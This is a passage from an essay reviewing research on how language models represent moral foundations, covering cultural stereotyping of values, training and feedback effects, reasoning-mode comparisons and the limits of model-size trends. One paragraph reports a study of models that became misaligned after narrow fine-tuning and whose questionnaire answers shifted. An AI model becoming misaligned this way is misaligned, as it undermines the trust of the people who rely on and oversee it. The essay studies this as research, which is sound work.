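Models also make mistakes about what other people value. Aliah Zewail and colleagues' *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* compared GPT models' estimates of the average person's values in 48 countries with survey answers from 93,198 people. The models tended to overestimate care and underestimate sanctity. PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* reports that the errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations when the researchers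 asked in local languages and compared the answers with new data from 4,666 people in nine countries. If designers used such a model to estimate people's current values, it could understate sanctity before any idealizing began.

### Training text and feedback

The tilt could come from a model's training text. Haslett and colleagues note that about half the text on the internet is in English. Chinese companies may also have trained their models partly on the output of American models, which would pass on the same values.

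Companies then adjust a model with further training, often using feedback about which answers people prefer. A common aim is to make models harmless, and Haslett and colleagues suggest that this could raise care scores in both Chinese and American models. They can't test this because companies keep most details of this training secret.

Researchers can learn more from models that are available both before and after this further training. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied seven such pairs. They recorded the numbers inside a model as it processed scenarios about one foundation, and subtracted the average for other scenarios:

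foundation direction = average for that foundation − average for the others

They then checked, for example, whether Reddit posts that people had labeled as about loyalty scored higher along the loyalty direction. All five foundations were distinguishable in all seven models before any further training, though sometimes only weakly. Adding a direction to a model's internal numbers also shifted its answers on the MFQ-2 in the expected way.

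Further training did not consistently strengthen care or weaken binding values in these internal patterns. It made care more distinct in one Llama model and sanctity more distinct in Mistral, and it made all five foundations less distinct in one Qwen model. But sanctity can become more distinct because a model gets better at recognizing sacrilege, even if it doesn't rate sacrilege as any more wrong. These results therefore don't show which stage of training caused the tilt that Kirgis found.

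Yu and colleagues also take the separate directions as support for morality having several foundations, against Gray and Schein's view that it is based on perceived harm. That doesn't follow, because a model can presumably also distinguish poisoning from stabbing, and both are harms.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found no sign that models without further training group the foundations into individualizing and binding values. The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity. However, the test was too weak to rule out the usual grouping, because six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect result would have given *p* = .10.

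More direct evidence shows that further training can change questionnaire scores. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) describes models that became misaligned after fine-tuning, which is extra training on a narrow set of examples. When the examples were trivia questions, the models' MFQ-2 answers moved towards the opposite end of the scale from the original models' answers, and retraining brought them back. Results were less consistent for models fine-tuned on computer code. Nobody had given the trivia models better arguments about loyalty or sanctity, so a change in a model's scores need not come from moral reasoning.

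### The same model with and without extended reasoning

Many recent models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users can often turn this off. Comparing the same model with and without reasoning is a cleaner test than comparing different models, because the training stays the same. Kirgis expected reasoning to move models away from binding values but did not run this comparison.

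In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) tested five models with reasoning off and on, using 100 scenarios, including five for each moral foundation. The models gave a verdict on each scenario and named the ethical theory behind it, such as utilitarianism. The table shows how often these answers changed when reasoning was turned on.

| Model | Average reasoning, in tokens | Verdict changed | Named theory changed |
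|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Reasoning changed few verdicts, and some of those changes were probably due to chance, since models sometimes gave different verdicts when Madur repeated a question in the same mode. Reasoning more often changed how a model explained its verdict. These results make it unlikely that reasoning has a large immediate effect on these models' moral judgments, much as the time-pressure experiments made such an effect unlikely in people.

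A selective effect could still exist. The percentages combine all 100 scenarios, only 15 of which concern binding values, and they don't show whether the models became more or less severe. Claude's 33 tokens are only a sentence or two at most. Learning to reason may also change a model's quick answers, just as long reflection can change a person's intuitions.

Reasoning can also change answers by removing errors unrelated to values. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates several reasons a model might lean towards "yes" or "no" on moral questions. For Claude Opus 5, the measure for one of these reasons was −0.32 with reasoning off and 0.02 with reasoning at its maximum. If a questionnaire mostly asks for agreement with statements about loyalty, a change like that could be mistaken for a change in how much the model values loyalty.

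### Why the size trend is weak evidence

It is tempting to read Kirgis's size trend as a sign that binding values look worse to better reasoners. But larger models also tend to differ from smaller ones in other ways, and the trend combines all of them:

difference between two models = effect of different text + effect of different feedback + effect of better reasoning

Kirgis measured only the total. Even if two models were trained on the same text and feedback, the larger one might simply learn more from both. If the people giving feedback prefer answers that emphasize harm, the model that learns more will emphasize harm more. Isen and colleagues suggested something similar about intelligent students and their professors. If a seminary trained models to respect religious authority, its largest model might show the most respect for it.

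Small models can also seem more similar to humans than they are. Andersen and Dichas found that some models gave nearly the same answer to every question, which put their average scores close to the human ones even though they failed the attention check. If weaker models in Kirgis's sample did this too, part of the trend would come from larger models being more likely to answer according to what each question says.

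A better test would start with models of several sizes trained on the same text. Researchers would train one copy of each with feedback from people who value loyalty, authority and sanctity highly, and another with feedback from people who don't, then test every copy with reasoning on and off. If size increased whichever values the feedback favored, larger models would just be better learners. If reasoning weakened loyalty, authority and sanctity in both sets of copies, but not care and fairness, reasoning would be a much more likely cause. Researchers would still have to read the models' arguments, because a model could have learned from its training text that "who does it hurt?" usually ends a discussion.
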